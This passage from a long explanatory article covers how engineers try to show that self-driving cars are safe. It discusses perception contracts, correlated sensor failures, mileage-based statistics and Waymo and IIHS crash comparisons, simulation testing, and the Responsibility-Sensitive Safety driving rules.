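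An earlier verifier had left 38 per cent of the car's possible starting states unresolved in the greyscale version of the problem. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of them, using the same kind of generator as the earlier studies. In the colour version, which nobody had reported verifying before, they resolved over 80 per cent of states with their new generator. Resolved states include both those the procedure proved safe and those it marked unsafe after finding a failure.

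These generators draw a runway or a single braking scene, and a city street is far more varied. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of images a system might meet in the real world. Hand-written geometric models don't solve this. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), they work well for runways and lanes but struggle in unstructured environments.

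### Why error rates do not simply multiply

Developers could give up on worst-case bounds and combine error rates instead, but the result depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of camera frames. If each miss is independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is practically never. Now suppose the detector recognises 99 out of 100 pedestrians in every frame but never recognises the hundredth, who is carrying a large sheet of cardboard. It still misses 1 per cent of frames, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now one in a hundred. At ten frames per second, ten misses last a second. A car at 17 miles per hour travels 7.6 metres in that time, which is more than it needs to stop.

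Even a few lasting errors can make the calculation badly wrong. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is never visible to the detector, and all other misses are random, the probability of ten misses in a row is about 10⁻⁴. That is 10¹⁶ times the figure for independent misses, even though 99 per cent of the misses are random.

The landing experiment shows how a percentage can hide this difference. About 410 of its 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, which gives a conformance rate of 98.6 per cent however they were spread across the landings. If they were spread evenly, each landing had about 14, and the aircraft could probably recover from each one. If most came in a single landing, that aircraft's position estimates could have been badly wrong for a long time.

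Combining the error rates of parts can also make a system look worse than it is. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) describes a camera system that detects drowsy drivers through a chain of software stages, each with its own nominal accuracy. In a chain of five stages, each wrong 1 per cent of the time, at least one stage makes an error 5 per cent of the time if the errors never coincide, but only 1 per cent of the time if all the stages fail on the same dark images. Some errors are also harmless, because a later stage corrects them or the car has time to recover. The paper lists calculating a whole system's accuracy from that of its parts as an open challenge.

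Worst-case proofs avoid the problem. The braking study, for example, allows the lighting to take any value in its range at every step, including the worst value for the whole run. The proof therefore holds however long the bad light lasts, but it covers only the conditions included in it. By contrast, the model in Peper and colleagues' paper redraws the surrounding conditions at each step. A fog bank that lasts a minute would probably violate that assumption unless engineers made fog part of the model's state.

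### Redundant sensors

Cameras, lidar and radar work on different physical principles, so each can detect things the others miss. Low sun may blind a camera but have little effect on radar. This is a good reason to fit all three, but it doesn't make their failures independent.

Suppose a camera and a lidar unit each miss one obstacle in a thousand. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Now suppose that all the misses happen in heavy spray, which is present 1 per cent of the time, and that each sensor then misses one obstacle in ten. Each still misses one in a thousand overall, but both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often, even though a miss by one sensor in spray doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. A third sensor with the same weakness would lower the figure to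 one in 100,000, compared with one in a billion if all three sensors' misses were independent overall.

Failures can have other shared causes. A parked van can hide a child from all three sensors. Engineers may train the camera and lidar networks on the same labelled scenes, so that both lack examples of the same kinds of pedestrian. A fault in the software that combines the sensor data can cancel the benefit of having several sensors.

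The rule for combining the sensors matters too. If the car brakes whenever any one of three sensors reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes for every sensor's false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree prevents some of that unnecessary braking, but the car then ignores an obstacle that only one sensor detects. Burgio and colleagues recommend formal verification to check that such voting schemes work as designed. This check is useful, but even a correctly programmed vote produces the wrong result when two of the three sensors make the same mistake.

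### One network from sensors to path

All of these contracts depend on a boundary between perception and planning, where engineers can compare an estimate with the truth. Some developers have removed that boundary by using an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a path. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compare this design with modular programs such as Autoware and Apollo. Modular programs are easier to interpret and verify, but errors can compound and information gets lost from one module to the next. End-to-end networks are simpler and cheaper to develop, but less predictable and harder to explain. Bozga and Sifakis consider neither design satisfactory at present.

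In their own proof, they divide driving into three situations: following a road, merging and crossing a junction. If the car's policy is safe in each of these, and the transitions between them meet some simple timing conditions, the whole journey is safe. Engineers can therefore prove that a few manoeuvres are safe instead of checking every possible trip. The proof assumes that a separate perception module supplies an accurate map of the surroundings, and that other road users obey the traffic rules.

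An end-to-end network may not report a distance to the child, in which case engineers can't write M(x). They could write a contract for the path itself, such as "the path never comes within half a metre of a person". But showing that the network conforms to it would mean solving almost the whole safety problem, leaving little for a separate proof about planning. The image-generator method doesn't need the boundary, since engineers can attach a generator to any network that takes images. But driving networks are far larger than the ones that verifiers have handled this way.

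Removing the boundary also has a safety advantage. A modular car typically reduces a cyclist to a box with a position and a speed, but the box doesn't record that she has just looked over her shoulder. A proof about a planner that receives only these boxes can be correct even though the planner lacks the best clue that she is about to turn. An end-to-end network can learn to use that clue without anyone having to describe it.

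Developers can try to keep both advantages by training one network to report the objects it has detected along with its chosen path. Such intermediate outputs help engineers find faults, but they support a proof only if the path depends on nothing else. If the path also depends on other signals inside the network, it can be wrong even when the list of objects is correct. The small vehicle that followed a sign down a hallway while reporting that it might hit something had this kind of fault.

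An independent checking layer is often a better basis for a proof. Fremont and colleagues describe Simplex, in which a monitor switches from the normal controller to a simpler, safe one when danger is near. Engineers need to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between controllers, but not the large network in the normal controller. The monitor might check each proposed path against formal driving rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

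The monitor still has to perceive the road, so it needs its own perception contract. Its task can be easier, since it may only have to detect that something solid is in the way, without identifying it. But if it relies on the same cameras or training data as the main network, it may miss the same pedestrian.

### Components that the carmaker can't inspect

A car contains parts from many companies, some of which compete with one another. Burgio and colleagues built a test vehicle that combines data from cameras pointed at the driver, cameras pointed at the road, and cameras on poles in a district of Modena, Italy. They wrote the driver-monitoring software themselves, so they could examine and change every stage. They expect that in industry, most modules will come from other companies, often ones that don't disclose how their modules work.

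Assume-guarantee reasoning suits this arrangement in principle. Each supplier states the conditions its unit requires and the behavior it guarantees under those conditions. The carmaker can then check that one unit's guarantees meet the next unit's requirements without inspecting the internals of either. Mitra's method of building contracts also works on sealed units, because engineers only need to run the unit and compare its estimates with the true values.

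The carmaker has difficulty checking whether its suppliers' promises are true. A supplier may quote 99 per cent accuracy without saying which roads and weather the figure covers. The carmaker can run its own tests, but when a unit fails, the carmaker can't look inside it to learn whether the cause is a rare fluke or something that will recur on every wet night. A camera unit and a lidar unit from different suppliers may still fail on the same objects, since both suppliers may have started from the same public dataset. The carmaker could discover this by testing the two units together, but only for the objects it thinks to try.

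Burgio and colleagues therefore suggest checking each unit's assumptions and guarantees while the car is running. This works well for a guarantee such as "a new estimate arrives every tenth of a second". It is much harder for a unit that predicts, with a stated confidence, that the driver will fall asleep in five minutes. A monitor can't judge the prediction when the unit makes it, and if the driver is awake five minutes later, a stated confidence of 80 per cent may still have been correct.

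## Can road miles and simulation take the place of a proof?

If engineers can't combine proofs about a car's parts into a proof for the whole car, they can still drive it on the road and count its crashes. This doesn't require a mathematical definition of a pedestrian or a formal specification of what the cameras guarantee. But serious crashes are so rare that this takes hundreds of millions of miles, and the result is an average over the conditions the cars happened to encounter.

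### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile. A fleet with that rate gets through n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn) when F is small. Engineers can claim with confidence C that a fleet's rate is at most F once a fleet at rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of getting that far. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

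n = −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95 per cent confidence, the cars must drive −ln 0.05 (about 3.0) divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person dies along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* uses the same rule of thumb to estimate that showing fatal crashes are at least 100 million miles apart takes roughly 300 million miles without a death.

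This calculation only sets an upper limit on the death rate. Measuring the rate takes many more miles, because the precision depends on the number of deaths. With x deaths, chance typically moves the count by about √x, so the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20 per cent requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer fleet would need more miles, since it would have fewer deaths per mile.

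It takes fewer miles to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers if it is much safer. Suppose a fleet has exactly as many deaths as its true rate predicts. If that rate is a fifth of the human rate, it takes about 460 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is safer. It takes about 1.1 billion miles if the rate is half the human rate, and more than six billion if it is only 20 per cent lower.

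### Can developers get by with fewer miles?

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could drive that far before releasing its cars. At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo (2026) analysed more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March, and Waymo's safety dashboard lists 271.3 million up to the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo can drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but 8.8 billion would still take more than 40 years. It also drives all these miles after its cars have started carrying the public.

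Developers can also argue that they know something about a driverless car's safety before it drives its first mile. For example, a computer can't get drunk, and Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes. A statistician can count such knowledge as miles already driven without a death. If it counts as 100 million miles, the fleet has only 175 million left to drive. But the crash data can't show whether 100 million was the right number, and Kalra and Paddock point out that driverless cars may bring new dangers, such as cyberattacks.

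Another option is to count injuries, which are more common than deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 for every death, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do. But 80 per cent fewer injuries would mean 80 per cent fewer deaths only if the ratio of injuries to deaths stayed the same, and it may not, because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes.

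In the single-author preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crash types among self-driving cars with that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of self-driving crashes that involved only one vehicle was 19 to 56 per cent of the share among human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 23 to 46 per cent. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes from the companies' written accounts, and it matched the official crash type only 74 per cent of the time. The errors don't seem to explain the single-vehicle result, since the model assigned too many crashes to that category.

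Single-vehicle crashes kill many people in human-driven cars, so driverless cars might reduce deaths more than injuries. But a rare software fault could kill someone without first causing minor crashes. The injury record makes a lower death rate plausible but doesn't measure it.

### Do old miles still count?

A fleet's miles can be added together only if the car was equally safe throughout. Suppose a company drives 300 million miles without a death, then installs a new planner and drives another ten million, also without a death. If the new planner is exactly as safe as the old one, the company has 310 million miles of evidence. If only the new miles count, the 95 per cent ceiling on the death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. The old miles should presumably count in part, since most of the car hasn't changed, but there is no agreed way to work out how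 much.

New cities raise the same problem. On Waymo's dashboard, crashes with a reported injury are 90 per cent below the human benchmark in San Francisco but only 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, a newer city, the cars have had no crash with a serious injury, which the dashboard shows as a 100 per cent reduction. But they have driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have had about a 15 per cent chance of having no such crashes.

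The overall reduction in injury crashes was 82 per cent at the end of March and the same three months later, even as the service grew. This is reassuring, but Atlanta supplies only 3 per cent of the miles, so it could do badly without changing the total much. According to Waymo, none of the five areas has much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about winter driving. The comparison also leaves out freeways.

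### What is now known about injuries

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The cars drove 50 million miles, compared with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

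Crashes of human drivers and robotaxis are hard to compare because people and companies report very different incidents. The companies had to tell the federal regulator about almost any contact, whereas people fail to report more than half of all crashes to the police. The team read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. Of 736 incidents across all companies, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo car. The team counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raises the cars' crash count.

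| Crashes | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side impact or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Waymo car runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Vehicle behind runs into the Waymo car | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
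| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with a nonfatal injury. Crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were too few to support a conclusion.

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles. According to the dashboard, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes per mile with any reported injury than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. The second figure corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. If the human figure is exact, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93, and nine injured a cyclist, against an expected 65. The improvement was smallest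 for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury against an expected 169.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods that its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. Their most recent peer-reviewed paper, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that the paper found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. Insurance claims, which don't depend on anyone calling the police, show similar reductions. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analysed 25.3 million Waymo miles. The analysis found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with newer cars with driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

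The size of the improvement depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS figure is about 1.3. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and adds crashes that people never reported. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and does not add unreported crashes. Both choices are defensible. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its benchmark, but only about 50 per cent below the IIHS figure. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo because its 0.67 includes every alleged injury.

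Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. Driverless crashes injure someone less often than human crashes do, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of that difference. They explain only a small part of the lower injury rate per mile. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, the ratio would have risen only from 0.19 to about 0.26.

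The type of road is harder to correct for. Almost half of the Waymo crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. No Waymo crash happened on a road with a limit above 45, but a fifth of the human crashes did. Mileage by speed limit isn't available for either group, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from driving on slower streets.

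Even so, on surface streets in the cities where Waymo has driven most, its cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Several methods with different weaknesses agree on the direction of this difference, and these biases seem unlikely to reverse it. IIHS's president says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that this is true "on a limited scale". Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a comparable rate for them. Even the IIHS study relies on mileage that Waymo chose to publish.

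### What remains open about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over the same distance on the same kinds of road, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have about a one in three chance of having none. With 95 per cent confidence, the data rule out only a fatal crash rate more than 2.7 times that of human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) likewise argued that 96 million miles were far too few to compare deaths.

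Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that alone doesn't show that its cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes that nobody dies, and it uses a national rate that includes freeways. Waymo's dashboard combines deaths with serious injuries, so it gives no separate death rate. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had none or one, that would be good evidence that they are safer, but two would fall just short of 95 per cent confidence. Most of Waymo's miles are recent, which helps, but they span several cities and many versions of the software.

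### A good average can hide a repeated failure

Suppose that once in every ten million miles, a child runs into the road in a way that Waymo's software never handles, and the child is always hurt. Over 271 million miles, that would add 27 injury crashes to the roughly 180 on the dashboard. The reduction compared with human drivers would only drop from 82 to 80 per cent, even though the car would have no robustness at all to this disturbance.

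Someone deciding whether to allow self-driving cars in a city may care mainly about how safe they are on average, but a headteacher whose pupils cross the street in front of double-parked cars would probably want to know how self-driving cars handle that specific situation.

Comparisons of averages also depend on which human drivers are included. Teoh and colleagues note that their human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Beating it shows that the cars drive better than people do on average, but not that they drive as well as a careful person.

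### Making rare crashes common in a simulator

Engineers can use a simulator to test one situation at a time, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, and repeat it thousands of times without hurting anyone. But simulating ordinary traffic at random wastes most of the effort because, as *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) points out, risky situations are very unlikely to come up that way.

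Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous events common in the simulation and then correcting the estimated crash rate to account for the change. Suppose one in 100,000 drivers who cut in front of the car leaves a very tight gap, and the car crashes in one in ten of these tight cut-ins and in none of the wider ones. The true crash rate is then one in a million cut-ins, so random simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce 50 crashes.

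Now let half of the simulated drivers leave a tight gap. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 tight cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash then gets a weight equal to the real probability of a tight cut-in divided by the simulated one:

weight = 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002

The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is correct. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce as many crashes as these 1,000 runs did.

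The method works only if the engineers know which events are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in one out of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, when low sun hides the other vehicle's brake lights. The true crash rate is then 11 in a million. Only about 500 of the 1,000 runs are ordinary cut-ins, so the chance of seeing at least one such crash is about half a per cent. The engineers would almost certainly report one in a million again, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. They also have to know how often tight cut-ins happen. If tight cut-ins are twice as common in another city, they will cause crashes twice as often there.

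It is hard to know which events in real traffic a test should make more common. A scene with a dozen vehicles involves thousands of small decisions, and almost every combination of them is harmless, so a program that tries to learn which combinations lead to crashes gets hardly any useful examples. Researchers call this the "curse of rarity".

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced the problem by removing uneventful moments from the data that taught simulated drivers which dangerous manoeuvres to make and when. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. Their method evaluated the car between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary traffic would have. A correction for the extra danger keeps the safety estimate unbiased, but only relative to the team's traffic model, which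 was built from recordings of human driving. If the model treats a manoeuvre as impossible, the test never includes it.

### Tests at the limit of what is possible

Engineers can also look directly for failures instead of estimating their rate. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four openly available driving programs this way: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. For each of the three driving situations in Bozga and Sifakis's proof, they calculated cases in which a safe manoeuvre is only just possible.

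Suppose a car waiting at a junction must travel 12 metres to get clear. If it accelerates by 2 metres per second every second, it needs about 3.5 seconds, and a vehicle approaching from the side at 15 metres per second covers 52 metres in that time. The waiting car can just make it across if the other vehicle is 55 metres away, but it must wait if the distance is 50 metres. A random test seldom falls between those distances, so Li and colleagues place their tests there on purpose. Any crash in these tests is the program's fault because a safe choice always exists.

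All four programs had major defects, including crashes, software failures and traffic violations. The crashes happened mainly because a program overestimated what the car could do when switching from a careful approach to driving across. Li and colleagues conclude that driving systems are still far from offering acceptable guarantees. Their evidence is strongest for the four programs they tested, which don't include the software in Waymo's cars.

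The method tests few cases because it assumes that a program that passes the hardest ones will also pass the easier ones. If that is true, a few dozen tests can represent a whole range of distances and speeds. Any well-designed autopilot should behave this way, but a neural network may not.

### A probabilistic guarantee for one simulator

Interfuser, a driving program built on neural networks, isn't always less safe when visibility is poor. Researchers tested it in the Carla simulator using QuantiVA, their tool for probabilistic verification. In one pedestrian crossing, it was more likely to come too close in clear, bright conditions than in thick fog or at night. The researchers suspect that it drives more cautiously when it sees less. An engineer who tested only the foggy night, expecting it to be the hardest case, would have missed most of the failures.

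QuantiVA is meant to give a guarantee of the form "with 99.9 per cent confidence, the car is safe in at least 99 per cent of cases". The cases are versions of one scenario, such as a vehicle ahead braking suddenly, with different speeds, distances and eight weather settings. The car must always stay at least 20 centimetres from everyone else. The simplest way to get such a guarantee is to test cases drawn at random and see whether any fails. With simulated runs in place of miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives −ln(0.001)/0.01 ≈ 691 runs without a failure.

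The tool also tries to establish a stronger result. It runs at least 1,000 cases and trains a small network to predict, from the settings, how close the car will come to a collision. It then bounds the prediction error for all but 1 per cent of cases. Finally, a verifier checks that the predicted distance minus this bound stays above 20 centimetres over the whole range of settings. The proof is feasible because the verifier analyses only the small network, which has two layers of 50 units, rather than Interfuser itself.

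Interfuser passed at one level or the other in both versions of the emergency-braking scenario, both versions of following a pedestrian, and one of the two pedestrian crossings. It failed the other scenarios. For the pedestrian crossing it failed, the tool split the range of settings in two and tested 2,933 cases in each half, finding 591 failures in one and 144 in the other.

The developers then spent up to 14 days searching for failures in the braking and following scenarios. They found six among 3,150 cases of following a pedestrian, in a version that had passed only at the weaker level. All six lay outside the part of the range that had passed at the stronger level. These failures don't contradict the guarantee, which allows up to 1 per cent of cases to fail, but they show that a worst-case guarantee would have been false.

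A 1 per cent failure rate is high for an emergency. If a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly once every 1,000 miles, a car that fails in 1 per cent of cases would have ten failures per million miles from this scenario alone. The human drivers in the IIHS study had about four police-reported crashes of every kind per million miles. As with the aircraft-landing contract, lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about seven million runs without a failure. At 2.3 minutes per run, a single simulator would need about 30 years.

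The percentage also depends on how engineers sample the test cases. QuantiVA samples each setting evenly from its range, so thick fog comes up as often as thin. Suppose the car fails only in low sun on a wet road, and such cases make up 1 per cent of the sample. On an eastbound commuter route, they might make up 20 per cent of the emergencies on a morning after rain. The car would then fail in 20 per cent of emergencies, although the guarantee would still be true for the original sample.

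Changing the simulator can change the result too. The 2023 simulation study traced some of the faults it found to the simulator rather than the driving programs. A simulator may also hide faults, for instance if its wet roads reflect no headlights. QuantiVA's developers accept that their method can't be applied directly to real roads, because nobody can describe a real street with a dozen settings or draw real streets evenly from a range. Engineers can check the simulator for some cases by staging them on a test track, as Fremont's team did with its hesitating pedestrian, and seeing whether the car behaves the same way.

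## What do formal driving rules prove, and on what assumptions?

A car in the middle lane of a crowded motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to show that nobody can promise a self-driving car will never crash. The paper, from Intel's driver-assistance company Mobileye, instead proposes requiring that the car never cause a crash, which it can achieve. Under the paper's rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car can evaluate a few formulas in an instant instead of solving a worst-case game against every other driver. The proof that a car following RSS won't cause a crash holds only if everyone else brakes, steers and walks within limits that somebody has to choose.

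### From avoiding crashes to avoiding blame

The law in many countries requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It doesn't define "reasonable", so courts decide case by case. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is one mathematical interpretation of this duty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build it from five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, give right of way even to those who shouldn't take it, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

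For each kind of encounter, RSS defines when the situation becomes dangerous and what each driver must then do, called the proper response. If two cars collide, a driver who didn't make the proper response is responsible. For example, two cars side by side on a motorway have no lengthwise gap between them, but this isn't dangerous while the sideways gap is large enough. If one car drifts too close to the other, the sideways gap is the last to become unsafe, so the proper response is to stop the drift, and a driver who keeps drifting is to blame for a crash. The other driver must still brake or move over if that would safely prevent the crash.

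Even with a green light, a car that has enough room to stop must do so if another car is stuck in the junction.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" favors a proof partly because road testing would take too many miles. It sets a target of a thousand times fewer fatalities per hour than with human drivers, and estimates that testing this on the road would take 30 billion miles.

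### The safe following distance

The rule against hitting the car in front shows how RSS works. Let v be the rear car's speed and u the front car's. The front car brakes as hard as RSS assumes it can, at b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops.

During the response time the rear car travels vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Braking from that speed takes another (v + aρ)²/(2b_min). Meanwhile the front car travels u²/(2b_max) before it stops. The initial gap has to make up the difference:

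d = [ vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − u²/(2b_max) ]₊

The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 56 miles per hour. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a be 2 metres per second every second (m/s²) and b_max be 8 m/s². The rear car travels 12.75 metres before it brakes and is then moving at 26 metres per second. If it is guaranteed to brake at no less than 4 m/s², it needs up to another 84.5 metres to stop. The front car needs at least 39.1 metres, so the safe gap is about 58 metres. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 42.25 metres after the response time, and the safe gap falls to about 16 metres.

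The same car could be able to brake at 8 m/s² in both cases, but its developer might guarantee only 4 m/s² because the road could be wet or the tyres worn.

### Caution against traffic flow

If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap d, a lane can carry 3,600 × 25 / (d + 5) cars an hour. The table gives the result for several assumptions about braking, with the other values unchanged.

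| Rear car brakes at least at | Front car brakes at most at | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 16 m | 4,300 |
| 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 24 m | 3,100 |
| 8 m/s² | no limit | 55 m | 1,500 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m | 1,400 |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 97 m | 880 |

These are upper limits for steady traffic with no lane changes. For comparison, the two-second rule gives a gap of 50 metres at this speed, which allows about 1,600 cars an hour.

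A developer can triple the capacity of a lane by assuming better brakes, but the proof then covers fewer real events. If the rear car keeps the 16-metre gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, then in the worst case the rear car hits the front car while moving almost 10 metres per second (about 22 miles per hour) faster.

If there is no limit on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the same group, claims that RSS can eliminate crashes without sacrificing traffic flow, and extends RSS to a system that brakes early for human drivers. The paper's guarantee applies when everyone complies with RSS. At the values in the table, whether traffic keeps flowing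 depends on how hard cars can be trusted to brake.

### How the proof covers a whole journey

A safe gap at one moment doesn't by itself show that the car will be safe an hour later. The proof covers later moments by induction, which means showing that if the car is safe at one step, it will also be safe at the next, and so at every step after that.

The car starts to move only when the gap is safe, and no collision can happen while the gap stays safe. When the gap first becomes unsafe, the car makes the proper response by reacting within ρ seconds and then braking at b_min or harder. The safe gap is defined so that this response is enough to avoid the car in front. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the car stops and may not set off until it is. In both cases the car continues from a safe gap, so the same argument covers the rest of the journey.

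RSS handles traffic by treating cars in pairs. A car with ten others nearby calculates ten limits on its acceleration and applies the strictest. The computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of cars, whereas a grid covering all of them would grow exponentially.

This only works because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the front car should speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. A car between a tailgater and a braking lorry would then have to speed up and slow down at once, so RSS omits the rule.

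Two results can be proved this way. The first is that a car following the rules won't run into the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than an assumed maximum, b_max. The second is that no collisions happen if every road user follows all the rules, an outcome called "utopia". Only the first result is much use to a company launching cars among human drivers.

### What the proof takes for granted

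The car has to know the gap and both speeds. In the worked example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 metre per second makes the calculated gap about 3 metres too short. If perception misses the front car, the car doesn't calculate a gap for it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond with a separate model of sensing errors. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate that their sensing system causes no more than one fatality in a billion hours. This assumes that at least two independent subsystems can detect each object. If two such subsystems each fail about once in 30,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. The calculation does not hold if both can fail for the same reason.

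The proof also assumes that the car's own brakes can deliver b_min. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many reasons why they might not, including overheated brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope and a tight bend, where the tyres need some of their grip for turning. Road conditions matter most when they affect the two cars differently. If both can brake at only 4 m/s², the 16-metre gap in the example grows only to about 19 metres, because the front car takes longer to stop too. But in snow the front car may brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

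Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps between cars travelling at 25 metres per second for many combinations of front and rear braking. The gap is 40.5 metres if the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the rear car is certain to manage at least 0.6 g. It grows to 695 metres if the rear car is certain of only 0.05 g, as might happen on ice. A car that always kept a 695-metre gap would be safe in far more conditions, but few people would want to ride in it or drive behind it.

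Other people can break the assumptions too. A driver may have fitted better brakes than the developer allowed for, or a car may slide backwards down an icy hill. The car ahead may also swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 metres per second with excellent brakes would need about 45 metres to stop for that vehicle, which is more than many drivers leave on a motorway. RSS lets the car follow more closely by assuming that the driver ahead is also keeping a proper distance. If that driver isn't, the following car may hit the stationary vehicle without being responsible. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it is then unclear whom to blame.

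### People the car can't see

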